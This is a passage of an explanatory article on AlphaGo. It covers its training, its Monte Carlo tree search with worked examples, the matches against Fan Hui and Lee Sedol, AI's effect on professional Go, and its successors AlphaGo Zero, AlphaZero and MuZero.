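If U was 61, for example, the supervised network played the first 60 moves, the program chose move 61 at random, and the RL network played the rest. The program kept only the position just after the random move and the final result.

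The supervised network and the random move made the positions more varied. The value network was supposed to predict the result of the RL network's play alone, so the program kept a position from after the random move. If it had kept one from ten moves earlier, the result would have depended partly on the random move, which was often a blunder.

With this data the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in the test, so the network was no longer memorising much. The small gap between these errors is better evidence of this than the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234, because the test games had changed too. Wu and colleagues trained a value network on 30 million self-play games of their own, and its average error on human games was 0.354. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred only because games between copies of one program are easier to predict.

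The value network was still a large advance in judging Go positions. In tests on human games, Silver and colleagues found it consistently more accurate than averages of rollouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts in which the RL policy network chose every move, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

The AlphaGo paper doesn't report how long the 30 million games took to play. Wu and colleagues played the same number in about three weeks on four GPUs. A label of +1 or −1 discards the margin of victory, so they also recorded the margin and trained a network to predict the winner for 41 levels of compensation to White, from −12.5 to 27.5 points. If Black finished 3 points ahead on the board, the game counted as a win for Black at every level below 3 and as a loss at every level above. Although a Go program's goal is to win by any margin, the margin is more informative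 to learn from than the result alone. With this network, their program won 60.4 percent of 500 games against the same program with an ordinary value network.

### What changed for the match with Lee Sedol

AlphaGo Lee, the version that played in March 2016, trained its value network on better games than AlphaGo Fan had. DeepMind disclosed this only the following year, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced AlphaGo Lee's successor, AlphaGo Zero. The RL policy network had played AlphaGo Fan's training games without any search, whereas the full program played AlphaGo Lee's, with its search running at high speed. The team repeated the procedure several times, so that each new value network strengthened the search, which then produced better games for training the next one.

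Suppose Black can save a large group of stones, but only with a precise sequence of ten moves. A policy network without search may miss the sequence and lose, so the position enters the training data as a loss. A program that looks ahead is more likely to find the sequence and win. Its result is closer to the position's value between strong players, like those AlphaGo would face.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) write in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* that the program searched very briefly in these fast games, for example for a quarter of a second per move. That is far less time than it used in a match, but about 80 times as long as the policy network alone needs to choose a move. They write that AlphaGo's improvement from version to version depended on the quality of these games, so the fast players had to be as strong as possible.

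AlphaGo's search has many settings, such as how much it explores unlikely moves. The best settings for quick games were very different from those for normal play, so Chen and colleagues tuned them automatically. Their method played 50 games with each candidate group of settings, modelled how the settings affected the win rate, and used the model to choose which settings to try next. For four important versions of the fast player, the tuning added 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points. A gain of 300 points means winning about 85 percent of games against the untuned version. Chen and colleagues don't date the four versions, so some may have come after the match with Lee Sedol.

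AlphaGo Lee's networks were also larger, with 256 filters per layer instead of 192, and were trained for longer. The whole process took several months. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Hassabis told Byford that AlphaGo didn't need much hardware to play, but that it took a lot to train the different versions and run tournaments between them.

In a later tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144. The gap implies that AlphaGo Lee would win about 97 percent of their games. It reflects both better training and faster hardware, because AlphaGo Lee ran on faster chips that Google, DeepMind's parent company, had designed for neural networks.

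### What AlphaGo learned from people

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first trained on 30 million moves by human experts, as Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo*, the announcement of the program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page also puts the human games first. People often say that AlphaGo taught itself Go from nothing, which is true of AlphaGo Zero.

Both accounts understate the self-play, however. They mention thousands of games, but the numbers in the 2016 paper add up to more than 31 million, or nearly 200 for every human game from KGS. Human games were a tiny part of the training data, but they influenced almost everything that followed. The RL policy network started with weights learned from them, and a network trained on them played the opening part of each game that the value network learned from. During matches, the policy that suggested moves to the search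 and the policy that played the rollouts had both been trained on human games.

AlphaGo Master's training started with supervised learning from human games, according to Silver and colleagues' 2017 paper. In May 2017, Andy Okun reported from a Go summit in China that Master, then the newest version, had trained entirely on the self-play games of its predecessors, but those predecessors had also learned from human games.

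On the morning after AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, Hassabis told Byford that DeepMind would try within a few months to drop the supervised stage, which used human examples, and start from random play. He expected the training to take longer, perhaps a few months, and said that doing this earlier wouldn't have made AlphaGo stronger. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples in 2017, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training.

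## How AlphaGo chose its moves, and the match with Lee Sedol

During a match, AlphaGo used its trained networks inside Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The supervised policy network suggested moves to examine, and the value network and the fast rollout policy evaluated the positions those moves led to. The networks' weights stayed fixed throughout the match with Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo did not learn from the games as it played them.

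### Four steps, repeated many thousands of times

The search builds a tree whose root is the current board position. Each branch is a move, and the program stores three numbers for it. The prior, *P*, is the probability that the supervised policy network gives the move. The visit count, *N*, is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. The average value, *Q*, is the mean result of those simulations for the player making the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

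Each simulation begins with selection. At every position in the tree, the program takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here "total visits" counts the visits to all the moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Silver and colleagues used *c* = 5 in the match with Fan Hui. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for a move with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as visits accumulate.

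Return to the position in which Black can capture three stones or play in the centre, and add a third option at the edge of the board. Suppose 100 simulations have produced these numbers:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.5 | 49 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Centre | 0.3 | 42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Edge | 0.2 | 9 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

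The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus for the edge move is 5 × 0.2 × 10 / (1 + 9) = 1.00. The next simulation tries the edge move, although it has the worst results of the three so far. Nine simulations are weak evidence against a move to which the policy network gave a reasonable probability.

Selection continued down the tree, alternating between the two players, until the simulation reached the end of the tree. The expansion step added a new position there once enough simulations had passed through the move leading to it. The threshold was around 40 visits, and the program adjusted it so that positions weren't added faster than the GPUs could process them. The program then ran the policy network once on the new position to get priors for the moves from there. It rescaled the network's probabilities before storing them, so a prior could differ from the raw output, especially for unlikely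 moves.

Next comes evaluation, which estimates who is winning at the end of the path. The value network gives one estimate, *v*. The rollout policy gives another by quickly playing out the rest of the game for both sides, with a result *z* of +1 or −1. AlphaGo weighted them equally:

V = 0.5 v + 0.5 z

If the value network outputs 0.4, V is −0.3 when the rollout ends in a loss and 0.7 when it ends in a win. A single rollout is very noisy, but the search averages thousands of them.

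In the last step, backup, the program goes back along the path, adds one visit to every move on it, and includes V in each move's average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. Suppose the simulation through the edge move gave V = −0.6. The move's average falls from −0.10 to −0.15 and its bonus from 1.00 to 0.91, for a score of 0.76, so the next simulation tries the capture.

When its time was up, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would have been riskier, because a move with only two visits could have a high average from two lucky rollouts. In the table, the capture has the most visits but the centre move has the higher average. In such cases AlphaGo searched for longer before deciding. It also searched during the opponent's turn, and after each move it kept the part of the tree that was still relevant.

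A single machine ran 40 simulations at once. To stop them from all following the same path, the program temporarily counted three extra losses against each move that an unfinished simulation had chosen.

### How the search reaches an unlikely move

A low prior delays when the search tries a move but doesn't rule the move out. If an untried move has a prior of 1 in 10,000, its bonus after 100 visits to the other moves is 5 × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.005, which is too small to matter. After a million visits, the bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.5.

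Meanwhile the favourite's bonus shrinks. If the favourite has a prior of 0.5 and nearly all the visits, its bonus is about 0.25 after 100 visits and 0.0025 after a million. If its average value is 0.4 and an untried move counts as zero, the unlikely move gets its first visit after about 650,000 simulations. If the favourite's average is only 0.1, that first visit comes after about 50,000. The search therefore tries unlikely moves sooner when the likely ones have low average values.

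AlphaGo evaluated roughly 60,000 positions a second, so it could run 650,000 simulations in about eleven seconds. Deep Blue had evaluated chess positions over 3,000 times faster, but Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaGo compensated by choosing positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely.

### What each component contributed

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's components by removing one or more at a time. Every version had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Versions without the policy network got their priors from a simpler policy based on small patterns of stones.

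| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Full program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only, with simple priors | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only, with simple priors | 1,457 |

AlphaGo was much stronger with search. The policy network alone was rated 1,373 points below the full program, and by the Elo formula it would win only about one game in 2,700 against it. Removing the rollouts, which are crude simulated games, lowered the full program's rating by 713 points, and removing the value network lowered it by 474, so the rollouts contributed at least as much as the value network. The two methods make different errors. The value network approximates the result of strong play but can be wrong about a position, while a rollout counts the final score exactly but gets there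 through weak moves.

The ratings are based on many pairings and predict the results of some of them poorly. The version without the value network beat the version without rollouts in 61 percent of their games, although the gap between their ratings predicts 80 percent. The rollouts' advantage over the value network may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

These results also help to show how much AlphaGo gained from self-play, which affected its moves in matches mainly through the value network. The RL policy network chose none of those moves, because the supervised network guided the search better. The selection formula may explain why. If reinforcement learning lowers the prior of a good alternative from 0.2 to 0.01, and that move is still untried, it needs 400 times as many total visits to earn the same bonus.

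The version without the value network had learned only from human games, yet it was rated 487 points above Crazy Stone, the best earlier program. The value network added another 474 points, but only part of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues also tried a value function derived from the supervised policy. It did worse in AlphaGo, but they don't report how much worse. Any gain it would have provided would be due to having many computer-generated games, not to reinforcement learning having improved the player.

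More hardware helped too, with diminishing returns. In tests at two seconds per move, going from one GPU to eight raised the rating from 2,181 to 2,890. A version distributed over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, reached 3,140. Adding over a hundred GPUs to that version raised the rating by only 28 points.

Fan Hui's rating was 2,908. If the extra machines had also added 250 points to the version without the value network, it would have reached about 2,670 and won roughly one game in five against him. This rough calculation suggests that AlphaGo needed what it had learned from self-play to beat a professional.

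### Ten games against Fan Hui

The distributed version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui from 5 to 9 October 2015. Each day they played one formal and one informal game. In the formal games, each player had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. The informal games had only the overtime periods. Fan Hui chose these conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

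AlphaGo won the formal games against Fan Hui 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. It won the informal games, which were played faster, 3–2, losing on the first and last days. Accounts of the match often leave out Fan Hui's two wins. Both came in the faster format, but ten games are too few to show whether the speed helped him.

This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. But Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, and many players thought the best in the world were far stronger. Lee Sedol, a 9-dan with 18 world titles, predicted he would win his own match in a landslide.

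### Five games in Seoul

Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, set out the match conditions and reported on each game. Each player had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. The prize was one million dollars. All five games ended in resignation.

| Game | AlphaGo's colour | Moves | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 March 2016 | White | 186 | AlphaGo |
| 2, 10 March | Black | 211 | AlphaGo |
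| 3, 12 March | White | 176 | AlphaGo |
| 4, 13 March | Black | 180 | Lee Sedol |
| 5, 15 March | White | 280 | AlphaGo |

In the first game Lee attacked aggressively, and AlphaGo fought back in a series of complicated battles. Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock. In the second game he played more cautiously, and AlphaGo surprised the commentators with several moves, especially move 37.

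Lee returned to his natural style in the third game. Behind on the board, he started a large ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a stone at the same spot and must play elsewhere before recapturing. AlphaGo won the fight and the game, which clinched the match. Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant move 78. In the fifth, AlphaGo made what looked like a mistake at move 48, and the game stayed close until the end. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, compared it to AlphaGo's mistake in game four.

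### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's near the right side of the board, further from the edge than convention recommended. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Lee later said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move. Google DeepMind quotes him as concluding, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

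Google wrote after the match that, based on its data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This figure is not AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning or the probability that AlphaGo would choose the move. It probably came from the supervised policy network, which was trained to predict human moves, although Google doesn't specify this.

If so, the policy network gave the move a very low prior, which made the search slow to explore it, and AlphaGo could choose it only if the simulations evaluated it well. Suppose the search had run a million simulations and 1,000 of them had gone through move 37. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the move's bonus would have been 0.0005. From then on, the search would have visited it more often only if its average value was higher than that of the moves a professional would have expected.

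The source of those good evaluations is less certain. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value during self-play, and that a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have explored such moves. The value network is a plausible source, but half of each evaluation came from rollouts, and looking further ahead can also show that a move that seems odd at first is good. Without the separate value-network and rollout averages for that position, we can't be sure that AlphaGo learned the move's value during self-play.

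The move's effect on the game is also less clear than its fame suggests. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed the game with KataGo, a later, very strong open-source program. KataGo estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 40 percent at the start, and the largest jump in AlphaGo's favour came at move 50, which Lee played.

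Move 37 may still have been important. A program like KataGo assumes good play from both sides, so its estimate often stays the same after an excellent move but shifts sharply after a mistake. Move 37 may have given Lee a difficult problem that he failed to solve thirteen moves later. However, KataGo's analysis suggests that AlphaGo had a decisive lead long before the stone's position became useful.

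### Move 78

In the fourth game, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board on move 78. Google gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo replied badly. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis tweeted that the program made its mistake on move 79 but thought it was doing well, and realised the mistake only on move 87. He clarified that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the value network's output, which was around 70 percent at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

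The low prior can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared. When it searched ahead, it used the same human-trained network to predict Lee's replies. Suppose a million simulations had reached the position before move 78, and the first few evaluations of the wedge had put it 0.05 below White's best alternative. With c = 5 and a prior of 1 in 10,000, the wedge would have received only about nine visits, too few to meet the threshold of 40 for adding the resulting position to the search tree. These settings come from the match with Fan Hui, and DeepMind may have changed them for Seoul.

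But the wedge's low prior can't explain move 79 and what followed, because by then the wedge was on the board and every simulation started from that position. AlphaGo had time to search the position and still overestimated its chances for several moves. Either the value network and the rollouts misjudged the position, or the search again neglected low-prior moves in the continuations that exposed the problem, or both.

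After the estimate fell, AlphaGo played a series of moves that commentators considered plainly bad. This was probably because it chose moves to maximise its estimated chance of winning, even when that estimate was low. If every sensible move leads to a narrow defeat, a crude threat can score better on average, because it wins whenever the simulated opponent fails to answer it correctly. The fast rollout policy missed the correct answer much more often than Lee Sedol would.

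Lee's move 78 probably did not force a win. In June 2016, Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the weakness and that the revised program kept Black's advantage after that move. If that is right, Lee won because he found a move that AlphaGo handled badly.

### Playing safe when ahead

Commentators also noticed that AlphaGo sometimes gave up points for no obvious reason. Irpan (2016), writing during the match, explained that such a game program chooses moves only to win, regardless of the margin. This follows from AlphaGo's reward, which was the same for any win.

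Suppose one move wins 90 percent of the time, usually by 20 points, and another wins 97 percent of the time, usually by one point. Their values are 0.80 and 0.94, so AlphaGo chooses the second. A human player might choose it too, but would find such a small difference in risk hard to judge and might keep the larger lead as insurance against later mistakes. When several moves all win 99 percent of the time, a ten-point gain doesn't affect AlphaGo's choice, so it may play a move that gains fewer points than the alternatives and is equally safe.

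Cerioli and colleagues measured this behaviour in more recent Go programs. They used KataGo to judge 200 games between programs of varied strength and 200 games between human professionals, counting as an error any move that lost more than three points. The programs made errors on 21 percent of their moves, compared with 5 percent for the professionals. When the team counted only moves made before either side's chance of winning passed 90 percent, the programs' error rate fell to 2.1 percent and the professionals' to 4.4 percent.

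Part of the difference comes from losing programs making hopeless invasions where a person would resign, so winners playing safe don't account for all of the 21 percent. Using KataGo as the judge may also favour programs built like it. But the results support the idea that once a program is clearly winning, the points it loses are a poor guide to its strength. They also show why the commentators in Seoul had a hard job, since a harmless concession looks at first much like a mistake, such as AlphaGo's move 79 in game four.

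### What five games can establish

A program with Crazy Stone's rating would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of winning at least four games out of five, even against Fan Hui. The result in Seoul therefore showed that AlphaGo was far stronger than earlier programs, and that a computer could beat one of the world's best players in a serious match.

The result was much weaker evidence that AlphaGo was better than Lee. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19 percent chance of winning at least four of the five games. A 95 percent confidence interval for its true win rate runs from 28 percent to over 99 percent. In Elo terms, that is anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee to 900 points stronger.

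Even this calculation assumes that the games were independent and that both players' abilities stayed fixed. AlphaGo didn't change between games, but Lee changed how he played. Yoo Changhyuk, another 9-dan commentator, observed that Lee tried to unsettle the program with difficult moves in game one and then played safe in game two. After game four, Song Taegon, also a 9-dan, thought Lee had begun to understand how AlphaGo played. In a longer match, Lee's results could have improved as he learned more about the program, or worsened as he got tired.

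AlphaGo Master, a later version, left much less doubt that it was stronger than top professionals. Around the start of 2017, it played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won them all. A program with a true win rate of 95 percent would win all 60 less than 5 percent of the time, so Master was probably at least 500 Elo points stronger than its opponents in that format. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in games with longer time limits. These results don't establish how strong the version in Seoul was, because Master was trained differently.

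A winning record cannot show that a program plays well in every kind of position. AlphaGo's collapse after move 78 was an early sign of this, and researchers later found ways to reliably beat even stronger Go programs.

### How people have played since

Professionals soon began to study with Go programs. Redmond had said after game five that AlphaGo could be a huge study tool once players could use it at home. DeepMind never released the program, but open-source alternatives began to appear in 2017.

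In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's creators, credits the improvement in human play to the creative moves of superhuman AI. The timing suggests that access to the programs mattered more than seeing AlphaGo's games. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) tracked the gap in quality between professionals' moves and those an AI would have chosen, allowing for differences between individual players. The gap didn't shrink after AlphaGo's debut, but it fell significantly after open-source programs and tools for analysing games with them became available. Players could see what AlphaGo had done from its published games, but having a program at home let them test their own ideas and see how its estimate changed.

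Larger studies also found improvement. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality and the share of new moves both rose after 2016 and 2017, and memorised AI moves didn't fully explain the improvement. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 moves and found that players' choices came to agree more with the AI's suggestions. The largest gains came early in the game, where uncertainty is greatest. The opening is also the easiest part of a game to prepare, since later positions rarely repeat.

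Players also began to play more alike. Go has many standard corner patterns, sequences that players regard as fair to both sides. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted how often each pattern occurred in professional games between 2003 and 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of the total. After the first public release of a strong program in February 2017, the top four's share rose to as much as 37 percent. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never occurred before, soon reached 18.7 percent.

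The change was greatest among the strongest players. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players could learn more because the programs rate moves without explaining them, so it takes skill to understand why a suggestion works. Professionals also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later positions they couldn't prepare for. The study had no comparison group of players without access to AI, but the sudden change after many stable years makes AI the most likely cause.

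In the latest study, published in October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues looked beyond the opening. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network, and used KataGo to estimate how strongly a change in one would affect the others. Their measure of "tension" is high when a single move can change the prospects of many parts of the board. Tension rose significantly in professional games from 1980 to 2026, peaking between 2016 and 2019 and then settling above its old level, closer to that of strong programs.

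Better play alone probably wouldn't produce this rise. Among amateurs, tension falls as skill increases, because beginners get into many cramped local fights. Modern professionals therefore seem to leave more of the board unsettled on purpose. Cerioli and colleagues attribute this to learning from AI, but the rise began around 2008, eight years before the match in Seoul. They note that the first programs using Monte Carlo tree search appeared at about that time. Those programs played at amateur level, so professionals had little reason to copy them. Something other than AI probably started the trend that AlphaGo's successors then strengthened.

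## Self-play without human games: AlphaGo Zero and its successors

Human games had shaped nearly every part of AlphaGo's training, so its victory in Seoul did not show whether a program could reach that level without them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

Silver and colleagues also simplified the program. Its input included only whose turn it was and where the stones stood in the current position and the seven before it. They removed the hand-designed grids that marked ladders or counted the empty points around a group. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and it output both move probabilities *p* and a predicted result *v*. The search no longer used rollouts and evaluated each new position using *v* alone.

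### Search as the teacher

Unlike AlphaGo Fan's policy network, AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of its training games, running 1,600 simulations each time in about 0.4 seconds. Its network then learned to imitate the search.

Early in a game, the network might give moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search starts from these and uses nearly the same selection rule as AlphaGo's. If the simulations through B go well, the search might end with 320 visits to A, 1,120 to B and 160 to C. Dividing by the total of 1,600 gives the search probabilities, π, of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, plays on to the end of the game, and records each position with its π and the final result *z* for the player to move.

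Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player to move won, this term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search gave high probability. Here it is 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The third term is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant, *c* = 0.0001. It keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

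After many such updates, the network gives B a higher probability and evaluates the positions after it more accurately. With this better guidance, the next search finds better moves, which become the network's new targets.

The reward affects the moves only indirectly. The result of a game trains *v*, which changes later searches, and those searches change *p*. REINFORCE makes every move of a won game more likely, including the blunders, whereas AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities follow the search results in each position, regardless of who won. The network also gets a target for every move, as it would from human games, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of a human expert.

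At first the network's outputs are random and the search is hardly better. But the rules still determine who won each game, and the winner is fairly easy to predict near the end, so the network can learn those positions first. Searches that reach them then produce better moves a little earlier in the game, and accurate predictions can spread back towards the opening, much as they do in temporal-difference learning.

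### Policy iteration

Silver and colleagues describe this loop as an approximate form of policy iteration, a classic RL method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value function of the current policy, and policy improvement uses those values to choose better actions. A player who switches to a higher-valued action in one state, and otherwise plays as before, will do better on average. In a one-player problem small enough for an exact table of values, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last. The process ends when no switch helps, at which point the policy is optimal.

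In AlphaGo Zero, the search performs the improvement step, because π usually favours stronger moves than *p* does. The self-play games perform the evaluation step, because their results show how often a player using the search wins from each position. Training then adjusts the network to match both π and the game results.

This compression is imperfect, and in self-play the opponent changes along with the player, so an update can make the program worse. Silver and colleagues therefore tested the network after every 1,000 updates. The new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of them. A version of equal strength would pass by luck about 2 percent of the time, while one 35 Elo points stronger would pass about half the time. The best version then played the next 25,000 training games.

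The loop also needed a source of variety, since a network that imitates its own search could keep confirming its own habits. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random in proportion to their visits, and after that it played the most-visited move. It also added noise to the probabilities at the root of each search:

P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

The values of η are random numbers that add up to 1, drawn so that a few moves get most of the total. If the network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, like that of the famous moves in Seoul, and the draw gives it an η of 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05, enough for the search to examine it seriously. The search soon abandons the move if it turns out badly, but if it does well, the search visits it more often and the network learns to give it a higher probability.

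### Three days and forty days

The first training run lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games and made 700,000 updates, each using 2,048 positions. At 0.4 seconds per move and roughly 200 moves per game, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about 12 years to play them all.

AlphaGo Zero then played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of that match, and won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A 100–0 record implies a true win rate of at least 97 percent, which corresponds to a gap of about 600 Elo points or more.

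After three hours of this run, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it handled territory and the survival of groups. It found corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations they hadn't known. AlphaGo Fan's input had marked ladders, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn them through self-play and did so only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

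In a second run, a network twice as deep trained for about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

With two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, close to the 87 wins that their ratings predict. Without search, its network was rated about 1,540 points higher than AlphaGo Fan's policy network, and even higher than Fan Hui. Adding search raised its rating by another 2,130 points, so after 40 days of training the search still found much that the network had not learned.

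### How much came from dropping human games

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the three-day version on the KGS games. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network. But the human-trained network was the weaker player when both used search, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. A network that plays better than the experts can be worse at predicting their moves because it will sometimes choose different moves.

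The paper's text also says that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but its table shows that AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, predicted them better. Its average error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network.

This experiment compares imitation with reinforcement learning. It doesn't test whether human games are a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than random play, because the network trained on human games got no further training through self-play.

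AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues measured the difference by training four networks on the same two million self-play games, so that only the design varied. AlphaGo Lee's networks had 12 layers in sequence. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Each block therefore has to learn only a correction, which makes much deeper networks practical. Switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more, partly because it saved computation but mainly, in their view, because one network with two tasks learns more general features.

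Together these gains come to about 1,200 points, most of the 1,446 that separate the 40-day AlphaGo Zero from AlphaGo Lee. But this doesn't show that the better design accounts for most of the improvement, because all four networks learned from games by a fully trained AlphaGo Zero and played with its search. The design might have gained less with AlphaGo Lee's data. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give most of the credit to the new training algorithm. The experiment can't rule this out, because that algorithm produced the games on which the four networks trained.

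AlphaGo Master helps separate the causes of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee. It used AlphaGo Zero's network architecture and training algorithm, but started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and rollouts. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee and only 327 weaker than AlphaGo Zero, so most of the improvement was possible without removing human games from training. Even the last 327 points might have come from dropping the old inputs or the rollouts. Silver and colleagues didn't report two runs that differed only in whether they started from human games. Their results show that human games were unnecessary, but not that leaving them out made the program stronger.

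### Chess and shogi

DeepMind next applied the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The new program, AlphaZero, predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, since chess games are often drawn. It no longer used rotations and reflections of the board, because turning a chess position sideways changes which moves are legal. It also dropped the 55 percent test and always used the latest network to play its training games.

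In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games. They trained a separate network for each, using 5,000 TPUs to play the self-play games. They tested the networks against Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, both winners of computer championships, and in Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

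| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | won 91.2 percent against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | won 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero won 155 chess games and lost 6, but its score was only 57 percent when draws are counted as half a win. That corresponds to a gap of about 50 Elo points. The gap is small because strong chess programs draw so many of their games against each other.

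The match was also a better test than the one DeepMind had first reported. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, with a fixed one minute per move. The later match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings. It was still hard to give the two programs equal hardware, since Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and couldn't use AlphaZero's four TPUs. But AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

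In Go, AlphaZero did slightly better than AlphaGo Zero even though it didn't use the board's symmetries. Both made 700,000 updates, but each of AlphaZero's used twice as many positions. The match therefore shows only that extra training could make up for not using the symmetries, which may still be useful.

The algorithm was therefore more general than the networks it trained. Plaat points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, and that AlphaZero carried nothing over from one game to another. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), also concedes that systems which master a specific skill often fail at even slightly modified tasks.

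### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. Outside board games, there is often no exact rule for what an action will lead to. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learned to predict the consequences of its actions and searched through those predictions instead of relying on the rules.

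MuZero has three parts, which are trained together. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the immediate reward and a new hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. To look three moves ahead, the search applies the first part once and the second part three times, without consulting the board again.

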